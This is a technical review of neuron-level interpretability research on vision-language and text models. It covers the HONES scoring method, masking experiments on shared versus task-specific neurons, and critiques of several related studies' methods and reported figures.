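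$$\alpha(v) = \log\frac{N+1}{\mathrm{df}(v)+1} + 1$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\mathrm{df}(v)$ is the number whose reference captions contain token $v$. Suppose that among 7,000 pictures, "a" occurs in the captions of 6,900, "cat" in those of 300 and "shoe" in those of 50. The weights are then 1.01, 4.15 and 5.92. Without them, words like "a" and "on" would have as much influence on the target as the words for what is in the picture.

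**Measuring what a neuron writes.** HONES takes the neuron's contribution to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and projects it onto the target:

$$c_i = (z_i w_i)\cdot u$$

This number, the neuron's write-in, is computed as in projection onto output tokens, but with $u$ in place of a single word. HONES then disrupts one of the important heads, $h$, and computes the write-in again, giving $c_i^{(h)}$. The difference $c_i - c_i^{(h)}$ measures how much of the neuron's support for the answer depends on that head.

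**Combining the heads.** The neuron's score for task $t$ is the weighted sum of these differences over the task's important heads, averaged over examples:

$$s_i(t) = \sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}_t}\omega_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[c_i - c_i^{(h)}\right]$$

$\mathcal{H}_t$ is the set of heads that are important for the task, and the weight $\omega_h$ is larger for more important heads. The 1% of neurons with the highest scores form the task-critical set.

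HONES scores neurons by the same procedure for every task, but a score of 0.5 for captioning is not comparable to 0.5 for retrieval, because the two refer to different target vectors. Only the ranks can be compared across tasks. Measuring BLEU-4 from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1 would multiply the weights of all captioning heads by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. The cutoff selects the same number of neurons for each task, even if one task depends on far fewer than another.

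### An example with two tasks and four neurons

Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, with stored vectors $(1, 0)$ for "cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "shoe". The target for question answering is "cat", so $u = (1, 0)$. The caption mentions both, and "shoe" gets more weight because it is the rarer word. If we ignore the other words and scale the two weights to add up to 1, the target for captioning is about $(0.4, 0.6)$.

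Head 1 (with weight 0.7) and head 2 (0.3) are important for question answering. Head 2 and head 3 are important for captioning, with weights of 0.5 each. Four neurons have the following output vectors:

- neuron A: $(1, 0)$, which promotes "cat"
- neuron B: $(0, 1)$, which promotes "shoe"
- neuron C: $(1, 1)$, which promotes both
- neuron D: $(2, 0)$, which promotes "cat" strongly and always has an activation of 2

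In question answering, neuron A has an activation of 2 in the intact model, 0.5 without head 1 and 1.5 without head 2. Its write-in therefore falls by 1.5 and 0.5, and its score is $0.7 \times 1.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1.20$. Neuron D's write-in stays at 4 whichever head the researchers disrupt, so its score is 0. The table gives the rest of the example.

| Neuron | Write-in for question answering (intact; without head 1; without head 2) | Score | Write-in for captioning (intact; without head 2; without head 3) | Score |
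|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0; 0.5; 1.5 | 1.20 | 0.4; 0.2; 0.4 | 0.10 |
| B | 0; 0; 0 | 0 | 1.2; 0.6; 0.3 | 0.75 |
| C | 1.0; 0.4; 0.6 | 0.54 | 1.0; 0.6; 0.2 | 0.60 |
| D | 4.0; 4.0; 4.0 | 0 | 1.6; 1.6; 1.6 | 0 |

If the task-critical set is the top two neurons for each task, it contains A and C for question answering and B and C for captioning. Neuron C is shared, A is specific to question answering, and B to captioning.

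Ranking by the intact write-in alone would instead put neuron D first for both tasks, followed by A for question answering and B for captioning. C would be in neither set, and D would be the only shared neuron, even though it promotes "cat" whatever the picture shows. HONES excludes neurons like D because their output doesn't depend on the heads that bring in information about the picture and the task.

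### Masking the top 1%

To check the rankings, Wang and colleagues masked each task's top 1% and measured performance on the 3,000 test images.

| Model and task | Intact score | Score after masking | Relative drop (%) | Relative drop for random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, question answering | 0.6520 | 0.4740 | 27.30 | 0.85 |
| LLaVA, reading text | 0.5760 | 0.4666 | 19.00 | 1.62 |
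| LLaVA, captioning | 0.1285 | 0.1031 | 19.80 | 2.30 |
| LLaVA, retrieval | 0.9328 | 0.8635 | 7.43 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, question answering | 0.6750 | 0.4287 | 36.50 | 2.45 |
| Qwen, reading text | 0.6580 | 0.5198 | 21.00 | 1.98 |
| Qwen, captioning | 0.2240 | 0.1684 | 24.80 | 3.30 |
| Qwen, retrieval | 0.9464 | 0.8958 | 5.35 | 0.15 |

HONES finds neurons that matter, because masking the same number of random neurons does very little. The two drops within a row can be compared because they share a metric and a starting score, but drops on different tasks can't. In LLaVA, captioning has a much larger relative drop than retrieval but a smaller absolute drop (0.025 versus 0.069), so the percentages don't show that captioning depends more on its most important neurons.

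NDCG@5 may also understate the damage to retrieval. If masking lowers the probability of "Yes" by a similar amount for all 50 captions, their order and NDCG@5 stay the same. But HONES can still give a high score to a neuron that promotes "Yes" for every caption if the neuron's activation depends on the important heads.

The relative drop across the four tasks averages 18.38% in LLaVA and 21.91% in Qwen. Wang and colleagues compare these averages with those from three activation scores and from versions of HONES that use attention heads differently.

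| Neurons masked | Average drop in LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Average drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HONES | 18.38 | 21.91 |
| HONES with random heads | 6.88 | 11.56 |
| HONES without heads | 5.33 | 8.21 |
| HONES with random noise in place of the average | 4.63 | 6.95 |
| Mean activation | 8.89 | 12.02 |
| Activation frequency | 7.72 | 7.53 |
| On/off entropy | 3.61 | 0.51 |
| Random neurons | 1.21 | 1.97 |

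Most of HONES's advantage comes from its choice of heads. Without the heads, it does worse than mean activation in both models. How the heads are disrupted matters just as much, since adding random noise gives worse results than leaving the heads out. This is a reason for some caution about the method, because no way of disrupting a head is obviously neutral. Even replacing a head's output with an average of the other heads gives the decoder an unusual input, because the decoder multiplies each head's output by weights learned for that head.

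Unlike the activation scores, HONES uses the correct answers, which is an advantage unrelated to attention heads. On question answering, HONES beat the best activation score by 16 percentage points in LLaVA and 14.5 in Qwen. It beat gradient attribution, the best of the other methods that use the answers, by 6.5 and 12 points. HONES is also faster, taking 8.3 seconds per example in LLaVA, less than a fifth of the time gradient attribution takes. There is no comparison with other methods that use the answers for captioning, reading or retrieval, where a common scale is hardest to find.

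As with question answering alone, the on/off entropy result does not test the score that Huo and colleagues used. A closer equivalent would compute entropy across the four tasks and mask the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. But this would produce a single list of selective neurons instead of a ranking for each task, and it would exclude neurons that are equally active in all four.

Some of the paper's numbers also need checking. The activation scores have identical percentage drops for reading text in both models. A misprint in one table can't explain this, because the paper also reports average scores before conversion to percentages. Those averages imply that Qwen scored about 0.590, 0.556 and 0.670 on reading after masking, which fits the repeated percentages.

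HONES's four results for Qwen (36.50, 21.00, 24.80 and 5.35) also appear in a table about other image collections and smaller groups of neurons. Two different sets of tests are very unlikely to agree exactly on all four. The results for the COCO images match the scores before conversion, so the table for the other collections is more likely to be wrong. The paper appeared in *Findings of ACL* in July 2026. The public code from Wang and colleagues includes scripts for rerunning the masking tests but no result tables to check these numbers against.

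The main result doesn't depend on the repeated reading scores. Without the reading task, HONES's average drop is 18.2% in LLaVA and 22.2% in Qwen, compared with 6.8% and 10.9% for the best activation score in each model. In the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, HONES's average drop over all four tasks is 19.31%, while mean activation gives 9.16% and random neurons give 1.24%. The reading results in that model differ from those for the 7B models.

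### What the score leaves out

HONES measures neurons only at the last token of the prompt. This is a sensible place to look for differences between tasks, because the model has processed both the picture and the instruction by then. It also produces one-word answers like "cat" or "Yes" at this point. But for a caption, it produces only the first word there, usually "A". The target vector gives little weight to "A" and a lot to words like "cat" and "shoe", which appear several tokens later.

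The captioning score therefore favours neurons that already promote the caption's content before the first word. If a neuron becomes active only just before "shoe" and makes that word more likely, the score doesn't count that effect. Reading has the same problem to a lesser degree, since only the first piece of "MERRELL" comes immediately after the prompt. The large drops after masking show that the selected neurons matter for whole captions, but not how many other important neurons the ranking missed.

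Like projection, the score misses neurons that affect the answer only through later layers. It also misses a neuron that helps the model answer "cat" by making "dog" less probable, if the neuron's output vector has no component in the direction of "cat".

Disrupting a head can only affect neurons that come after it, which is a more serious problem for comparing tasks. If a neuron is in a layer before all of a task's important heads, its write-in stays the same whichever of them is disrupted, so its score for that task is exactly zero. In LLaVA, neurons in late layers come after all 30 important heads, and each head can add to their scores, while neurons in middle layers may come after only a few.

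Wang and colleagues find that the most important neurons are concentrated in layers 10 to 20 and above layer 25. Those for retrieval peak in the middle layers, while the other three tasks have more in the deep layers. They suggest that retrieval depends more on matching the picture with the text, and the other tasks more on producing words. This may be right, but the score could produce a similar pattern by itself. The important heads for retrieval tend to be in the early and middle layers, and those for reading and captioning in the middle and late ones, so neurons in the middle layers have more opportunities to score well for retrieval.

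This can affect which neurons count as shared. Suppose the first important head is in layer 5 for retrieval and layer 12 for captioning. A neuron in layer 8 could then be in the task-critical set for retrieval but never in the set for captioning, even if masking it would damage both tasks equally. Researchers could reduce this bias by comparing only layers that come after an important head for every task, or by ablating early neurons directly.

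## The view that shared neurons matter most

Masking a task's whole top 1% of neurons removes shared and task-specific neurons together, so researchers can't tell which kind caused the drop in performance. Wang and colleagues therefore also masked each of the 15 groups separately, in the same two models and on the same four tasks. Their results are the main evidence that shared neurons matter most.

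### Masking one group at a time

Each task has eight associated groups of neurons, one specific to that task and seven shared with other tasks. The researchers masked each group in turn and measured the relative drop in score on every task associated with that group. The table compares the most damaging of the seven shared groups with the task-specific neurons. A negative value means the score improved.

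| Model and task | Most damaging shared group | Drop (%) | Drop for task-specific neurons (%) | Drop for random neurons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, question answering | Question answering and retrieval | 10.70 | 5.90 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA, reading text | Question answering and reading | 9.80 | 6.50 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA, captioning | Question answering, reading and captioning | 14.30 | 6.20 | −1.10 |
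| LLaVA, retrieval | Question answering and retrieval | 6.30 | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Qwen, question answering | Question answering and retrieval | 26.01 | 14.80 | 1.25 |
| Qwen, reading text | Question answering and reading | 12.50 | 9.20 | 1.70 |
| Qwen, captioning | Question answering, reading and captioning | 16.12 | 7.35 | 2.25 |
| Qwen, retrieval | Question answering and retrieval | 3.41 | 1.80 | 0.38 |

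Masking the shared group hurts performance more in all eight rows, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3. The same groups have the larger effect in both models, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one model's ranking. The largest effect is on question answering in Qwen, where masking the neurons shared with retrieval lowers accuracy from 0.675 to about 0.50.

Masking this one group lowers Qwen's question-answering performance about 70% as much as masking the whole top 1%, which lowers it by 36.5%. This doesn't make the group responsible for 70% of the damage, because the groups' effects overlap. The drops from masking the eight question-answering groups one at a time add up to 64%, far more than the drop from masking them all at once, so no group has a fixed share of the total.

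Task-specific neurons make up most of the task-critical neurons in both models, so masking the shared groups probably causes the larger drops with fewer neurons. To check whether the number of neurons explained the drops, the researchers masked random sets as large as the shared group in each row and averaged over ten draws. The average drop was never above 2.25%.

A stricter control would use an equal number of task-specific neurons, because highly ranked neurons should do more damage than random ones whether or not they are shared. The comparison also favours shared neurons because it uses only the most damaging of seven groups. In every row, the other six do less damage than the task-specific neurons. The results therefore support a claim about a few groups rather than shared neurons in general.

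The task-specific labels are fairly accurate. Masking the neurons specific to one task never lowers another task's performance by more than 2.4%, and it sometimes helps. For example, Qwen answers questions 3.4% better without its reading-only neurons and reads 3.8% better without its caption-only neurons. We can't check the shared groups' labels this way, because Wang and colleagues report the effects of masking those groups only on the tasks that share them. The neurons shared by question answering and reading might also matter for captioning, even though they fall outside the top 1% for that task.

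### Question answering as a hub

Every group in the table includes question answering. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a hub effect, in which neurons that matter for question answering support a wide range of vision-language tasks. Masking the neurons shared by all four tasks lowers performance by only 0.2% to 3.9% in LLaVA and 0.95% to 5.25% in Qwen. The researchers conclude that particular combinations of tasks have their own "bridges" instead of relying on one universal subnetwork.

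Two of the eight rows can't count as evidence for a hub, because every group that the researchers tested on question answering includes that task by definition. In the other six rows, four of the seven shared groups for each task include question answering, so one of those four would often rank first even if question answering had no special role. Finding such a group first in all six rows is still more than we would expect by chance, but the results come from only two models and three tasks, so they are not six independent tests.

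The three groups in the table share no neurons, so the hub is also not a single set. Reading and retrieval each depend on a different part of the question-answering set, and these parts differ in how much they matter for question answering itself.

| Shared group | Drop in question answering, LLaVA (%) | Drop in question answering, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | 10.70 | 26.01 |
| With reading | 1.30 | 3.90 |
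| With reading and captioning | 1.40 | 4.80 |

All these neurons are in the top 1% for question answering, but only those shared with retrieval have a large effect on it. The others matter mainly for the other tasks. Masking the neurons shared with reading lowers LLaVA's reading performance by 9.8%, and masking the three-task group lowers its captioning performance by 14.3%. Other neurons may be able to replace them in question answering but not in the other tasks, or their high scores may overstate their importance to question answering. Either way, a neuron can rank highly for several tasks when only one of them depends on it much.

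HONES may also contribute to the pattern, because it can score only neurons that come after a task's important heads. Question answering has important heads throughout the model, so its set of neurons can overlap with all the others, while the sets for retrieval and captioning have less room to overlap with each other. This could make question answering look like a hub in counts of shared neurons, but it doesn't explain why masking some of those neurons does so much damage.

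Another possibility is that question answering is the broadest of the four tasks. Every picture in the collection contains text, so some of the questions may be about what a sign or label says, and a model would need its reading neurons to answer them. The overlap would then show only that the question-answering data includes some reading, not that reading depends on a general question-answering mechanism.

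Captioning is the only task for which the most damaging group of neurons is one shared by three tasks. Wang and colleagues suspected that text in the pictures was responsible. When they covered the text, the most damaging group became the neurons shared by question answering and captioning.

### The test on other pictures

Wang and colleagues found the groups using COCO photographs, so the groups might not matter for other pictures. To check, they repeated the masking on three other collections. GQA has questions that require reasoning about the objects in a scene and how they relate, and its designers balanced the answers to make guessing less effective. TextVQA has questions that require reading text in a picture. Flickr30k has photographs with several captions each, and Wang and colleagues used it for both captioning and retrieval.

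| Collection and task | Task-specific neurons: drop (%) | Best pair: drop (%) | Best triple: drop (%) | All four tasks: drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA, question answering | 6.90 | 36.50 | 1.20 | 0.62 |
| TextVQA, reading | 3.40 | 21.00 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Flickr30k, captioning | 11.00 | 6.30 | 24.80 | 3.00 |
| Flickr30k, retrieval | 1.60 | 5.35 | 1.10 | 1.20 |

The most damaging groups are the same as on COCO. They do between 2.3 and 6.2 times as much damage as the task-specific neurons, generally a larger gap than on COCO. If the numbers are right, this is the strongest evidence for the view.

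However, the four largest values are identical to Qwen's drops on COCO after masking the whole top 1%. Masking the groups alone reduced Qwen's performance on COCO by only 26.01%, 12.50%, 16.12% and 3.41%, so if the table is correct, masking them would have to do considerably more damage on unfamiliar pictures. The table doesn't specify which of the two models it describes. The publication record in *Findings of ACL* lists no correction.

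Without these four values, the task-specific neurons would have the largest drop in every row, so until someone reruns the test, the evidence for the hub is limited to the COCO photographs.

### Units shared by a text model and a vision-language model

Cui and colleagues also conclude that shared neurons are essential, but they compare two models instead of two tasks. They look for units that both a text-only model and a vision-language model need to solve multi-step problems. These units can be in the feed-forward layers or in the query, key and value matrices, which attention uses to select and copy information from other tokens.

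They gave the text model arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and gave the vision-language model geometry problems with diagrams from Geo3K. Each input also contained the model's own worked solution, so that the activations would reflect the reasoning as well as the question. A unit belongs to a model's set if removing it changes the model's output enough on every input:

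$$\mathcal{N} = \{\,i : \lVert F(x)-F_{-i}(x)\rVert \ge \sigma \ \text{ for every input } x\,\}$$

Here $F(x)$ is the vector output of the intact model, $F_{-i}(x)$ is the output with unit $i$ set to zero, and $\sigma$ is a threshold. To save computation, the researchers measured the change in the output of the unit's own layer instead of the whole model. For a feed-forward neuron, this change is the size of the neuron's contribution $z_i w_i$ to the residual stream. A unit is shared if it is in both models' sets.

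Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B share 4,703 of the 6,312 units in either model's set, an intersection over union (IoU) of 74.5%. Three other pairs of models have an IoU of 68% to 72%, and a fifth pair has 48%.

The researchers then set the weights of the shared units to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen units from the same layers and matrix types. The table gives some results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

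| Benchmark | Intact model | Without shared units | Without random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with pictures), step-by-step answers | 48.8 | 0 | 36.4 |
| MME (perception and reasoning) | 1,681 | 0 | 1,510 |
| POPE (whether an object is in the picture) | 86.2 | 0 | 75.9 |
| ScienceQA (multiple-choice science questions) | 54.5 | 0 | 45.6 |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 0.503 | 0 | 0.482 |

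Two other vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Intern2.5-VL-4B, also scored zero on every benchmark without their shared units. Cui and colleagues conclude that these units are both necessary for multi-step reasoning and specific to it. The evidence that they are necessary is strong because the random control, which matches the shared units in both number and location, produces a much smaller drop in scores.

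The models in each pair have a common ancestor, which makes the high overlap less surprising. Models that start from the same weights will probably have similar activations at corresponding positions if later training doesn't change them much. Cui and colleagues list Llama 3 as the backbone of both models in the pair with 48% overlap, LLaVA-Next-8B and a Llama model from DeepSeek. Yet they present this pair as evidence of sharing between models with different language backbones.

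The overlap can still be meaningful when the models share an ancestor. If a vision-language model inherited its reasoning from a text model, we would expect it to use the same units. But we would also expect high overlap if those units had nothing to do with reasoning. The researchers could distinguish these possibilities by measuring the overlap on inputs that require no reasoning, such as simple descriptions. If it were just as high there, it would reflect the models' common origin rather than a shared way of solving problems.

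The selection rule makes this concern more serious because it requires a unit to have a large effect on every input, which favours units that contribute about the same amount whatever the problem is. A neuron with a steady activation of 20 could easily meet this requirement, and setting it to zero could damage performance on every task, even though it carries almost no information about any particular problem. The rule also excludes units that are essential for some kinds of problem but inactive on others, although these units are good candidates for specialised reasoning units.

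The scores of zero on every benchmark suggest a general breakdown in which the model no longer produces usable answers. POPE requires only a "yes" or "no", so a model that guessed would get about half of the answers right. The reported POPE score may be an F1 score, which would be 0 for a model that always answered "no". But ScienceQA is multiple choice, and a model that always chose the same option would still get some questions right. According to *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), removing only a few neurons can make a vision-language model break down.

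Cui and colleagues have some separate evidence of a link with mathematics. They amplified individual units by multiplying their activations, then counted the words in the model's output. One feed-forward unit in the text model favoured words such as "cube" and "square", while units in other models favoured punctuation or word fragments. GPT-4o classified each unit's ten most frequent words, and by this measure about 80% of the units in Qwen2.5-VL-7B were related to mathematics. However, the count doesn't subtract the words that the model would have produced without amplification. If the inputs were mathematics problems, many of those words would have been mathematical anyway.

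Even if the units were specific to reasoning, the experiment wouldn't show that shared units matter more than unshared ones, because it compares the shared units with random units, most of which had not passed the selection test. A direct comparison would remove the units that passed in the vision-language model but not in the text model. Moreover, most of the shared units are in the key matrices, some are in the value matrices, and few are in the feed-forward layers. The collapse therefore provides little evidence about feed-forward neurons, which make up the HONES groups.

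### Similar findings in text-only models

In *Sharing Matters*, the largest effects come from neurons that are shared across languages. The researchers translated each input into ten languages and recorded which neurons were active at the last token. They called a neuron "all-shared" for that input if it was active in every language and "specific" if it was active in only one. In BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, all-shared neurons contributed most to the output, and disabling them lowered performance by up to 91.6%.

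This result follows partly from the definitions. A neuron specific to French is inactive on a German question, so disabling it can hardly affect the answer, whereas an all-shared neuron is active in every language. The comparison is therefore partly between active and inactive neurons. Also, almost no neuron kept the same label across all examples of a task that tested factual knowledge, so the labels describe how a neuron behaves on one input better than they describe a permanent role.

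Two other studies compare tasks, as the HONES experiment does. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) describes the top 0.5% of neurons for each of seven tasks. At least 5% of these neurons are shared across tasks in two Gemma models, while one task in GPT-OSS-20B has almost no overlap with the others. The researchers removed the neurons common to all seven tasks from each list and tested the rest. In four models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the remaining neurons affected accuracy only on the task they came from.

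*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for four tasks. Changing the activations of the neurons common to all four had consistent effects across the tasks, whereas changing the other neurons mainly affected their own task.

Both results show that shared neurons affect more tasks, but they don't show that these neurons matter more for any one task. The neurons left after removing the shared ones clearly still mattered for their own tasks. The HONES results suggest that neurons shared by more tasks don't always matter more for each one, because the neurons shared by all four tasks did less damage to each task than those shared by the best pair or triple.

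The closest text-only parallel concerns two objectives rather than tasks. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied reward models, which score a language model's responses to teach it which ones people prefer. They trained 54 reward models, using six small base models and three random seeds, to prefer helpful responses, harmless responses, or both. In each, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest mean activation on the relevant data.

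Ablating the selected neurons lowered accuracy by about 12 points on harmlessness tasks in the harmless models, and by about 7 points on helpfulness tasks in the helpful ones. The two objectives shared nearly half of the selected neurons. These made up less than 5% of all neurons, but Tanwar and Atanasova found that they had a disproportionate influence on the models' behaviour. The neurons were scored by mean activation, so some of them may be highly active on any text.

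The researchers also copied the activations of shared neurons from the single-objective models into a model trained on both objectives. Its scores moved in one direction with activations from the helpful model and in the opposite direction with activations from the harmless model. The shared neurons were important for both objectives but carried conflicting information for each, so their importance did not show that the two objectives relied on the same computation.

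## The view that overlap maps related tasks and specialised neurons do most of the work

On this view, two tasks that share many of their top neurons are probably related, for example because both require arithmetic. But a neuron that ranks high for several tasks isn't necessarily more important than one that ranks high for a single task, and performance on a task depends mostly on neurons specialised for that kind of problem.

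The best evidence for this view comes from text-only models. The evidence for image tasks is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that most task-critical neurons are task-specific, but the groups of neurons that did the most damage when masked were shared across tasks.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, which associates each with a different network in the human brain. Eight tasks test grammar and word meaning, and 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Neuroscientists haven't tested many of these tasks on people, so some of the assignments to domains are educated guesses.

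Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different correct answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers kept a task for a model only if the model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of the pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

They scored neurons by attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if a neuron's activation came from the alternative prompt:

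$$A_i = \left(z_i^{\text{orig}} - z_i^{\text{alt}}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{orig}}$ and $z_i^{\text{alt}}$ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and $L$ is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the alternative answer. A neuron scores high if it responds to the difference between the prompts and that response favours the correct answer. The researchers measured activations at the last token of the prompt, summed the scores over all examples and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model.

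Across the six models, the average IoU was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. At these averages, two sets of 2,000 neurons share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. A clustering algorithm that used only the overlaps sorted the tasks into four groups that closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 is a perfect match and about 0 is a random one).

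The researchers then ablated the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not.

| Domain | Tasks | IoU within the domain (%) | IoU with other domains (%) | Drop on other tasks in the domain (points) | Drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
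|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average would be about 19 points. Language neurons are the most selective, while the ablation result for social reasoning is not statistically significant.

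The experiment never tests a task after ablating that task's own top neurons. The same-domain drops therefore come from neurons that matter for at least two tasks. The results are good evidence that neurons specialise in domains, but they don't show that neurons specific to a single task matter most. Ablating a task's whole set barely affects the other domains, which suggests that the selected neurons contribute little outside their own domain.

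### How much depends on these neurons

The size of the drops depends heavily on the type of ablation. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the alternative prompt, which can push the model towards the alternative answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, they also tried replacing activations with their average or with zero.

| Domain | Same-domain drop with alternative activations (points) | With average activations (points) | With zero (points) |
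|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With all three methods, the drop is larger within a domain than across domains, so the evidence for specialisation doesn't depend on misleading the model. But the model can still solve most of the problems when these neurons carry no information about them. The claim that specialised neurons account for most of the model's performance is therefore too strong for the top 0.1%, and other neurons must either contribute substantially or be able to compensate.

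Ablating more neurons makes the effect less selective. With alternative activations and a cutoff of 5%, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy falls by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points across domains.

### Whether the domains come from the data

Tasks in the same domain have similar prompts, which might explain why their neurons overlap. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures. The best was SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. The other three scored between 0.04 and 0.36, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap.

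They also found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure of similarity they used. But the effect of domain was much smaller after accounting for SBERT similarity (a coefficient of 0.14) than after accounting for the other measures (0.38 to 0.47). Some of the overlap therefore probably reflects similar subject matter.

The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of the language pairs. It did so in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, because it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6.

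Han and colleagues conclude that the domains appear only in models that can solve the tasks. They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but their measure of effect size is 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models. The GPT-2 result shows that the method doesn't automatically produce four domains from these prompts. However, if a model doesn't distinguish between two prompts, attribution patching has little to measure, so we would expect a weak pattern however the model's neurons are organised.

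In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) also used minimal pairs but found much weaker grouping. They studied five tasks about linguistic form, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city. In five models with two to eight billion parameters, the median IoU between circuits was 15% for pairs of form tasks, 11% for pairs of the other tasks and 11% for mixed pairs. The circuits did show a division in performance, because those for form tasks did better on other form tasks than on the remaining tasks.

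The results may differ because the studies compared different units. Hanna and colleagues compared connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so two tasks could use the same connection while relying on different neurons within a layer. Han and colleagues also studied much larger models and divided reasoning into three domains. But that division can't explain why the form tasks had so little in common, since both studies treat language as one category and share some language tasks.

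### What minimal pairs cancel

Minimal pairs can isolate neurons that respond to one difference between two prompts, but comparing the prompts cancels out any activation they share. To solve 86 + 15 or 86 + 16, for example, a model has to identify the problem as addition. Suppose one neuron helps with this and has an activation of 6 on both prompts, while another responds to the 5 in "15" and has activations of 2 and 0. If the gradient is 0.3 for both neurons, multiplying activation by gradient on the first prompt gives scores of 1.8 and 0.6, so the addition neuron ranks higher. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference in activation between the prompts, which gives 0 and 0.6, so it misses the addition neuron however much the answer depends on it.

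The logit difference also cancels out the effect of neurons that make every number more likely. Such a neuron raises the logits of both answers equally, so its gradient is zero, even though without it the model might respond with a word instead of a number.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the same limitation. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that distinguish the two people, but misses those that recognise a political leader or help the model answer with a country, because the model uses them for both prompts. Ordinary ablation can detect these components, but Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend contrasting prompts because this lets researchers choose which information to change and keeps activations closer to normal. The contrast also excludes neurons that are always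 highly active but carry almost no information about the problem.

According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a model behind its behaviour, the alternative input "defines the task to a large extent". This matters for Han and colleagues' domains because their physical reasoning tasks don't all change the same part of the prompt. In seven of them, the alternative prompt describes a different situation, such as an iron chain in a swimming pool instead of a rubber duck in a bath. Another task asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and its alternative prompt asks which is harder. Both versions require the same knowledge, so the contrast may cancel out neurons that represent it and favour neurons that respond to "easier" or "harder". Three of the four logic tasks similarly switch between asking which statement is right and which is wrong.

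This could make the domains look more separate than they are. Neurons that help the model follow instructions or choose between options are good candidates for sharing across domains, and they may well have the same activation on both prompts in a minimal pair. Minimal pairs can also hide sharing within a domain, for example when a neuron responds to addition in several arithmetic tasks. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

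The ablation tests can't show whether attribution patching missed important neurons. The main test replaces a neuron's activation with an alternative activation. If both are 6, nothing changes, so the test can miss the same neurons as the attribution patching score. Average and zero ablation don't have this problem, but Han and colleagues applied them only to neurons that attribution patching had already selected.

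Their closest reply to this objection is that the contrastive design didn't produce the same domains in GPT-2. This is evidence that the contrast doesn't create the domains, but not that it finds all the important neurons. A model could have specialised neurons for each domain and also general-purpose neurons that minimal pairs can't detect. Researchers could look for the general-purpose neurons by scoring neurons on the same 46 tasks without a contrast and ablating any that rank high in several domains.

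### Seven tasks without minimal pairs

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* provides a partial comparison because it scores units by gradient attribution, without an alternative prompt. The researchers used three sets of legal questions on Chinese, US and Swiss law, and one task each for mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. Their neuron counts include units in the query, key and value parts of attention as well as feed-forward neurons.

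They selected the top 0.5% for each task and counted the units common to all seven.

| Model | Units selected per task | Common to all seven tasks | Share of each task's set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6 |
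| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9 |

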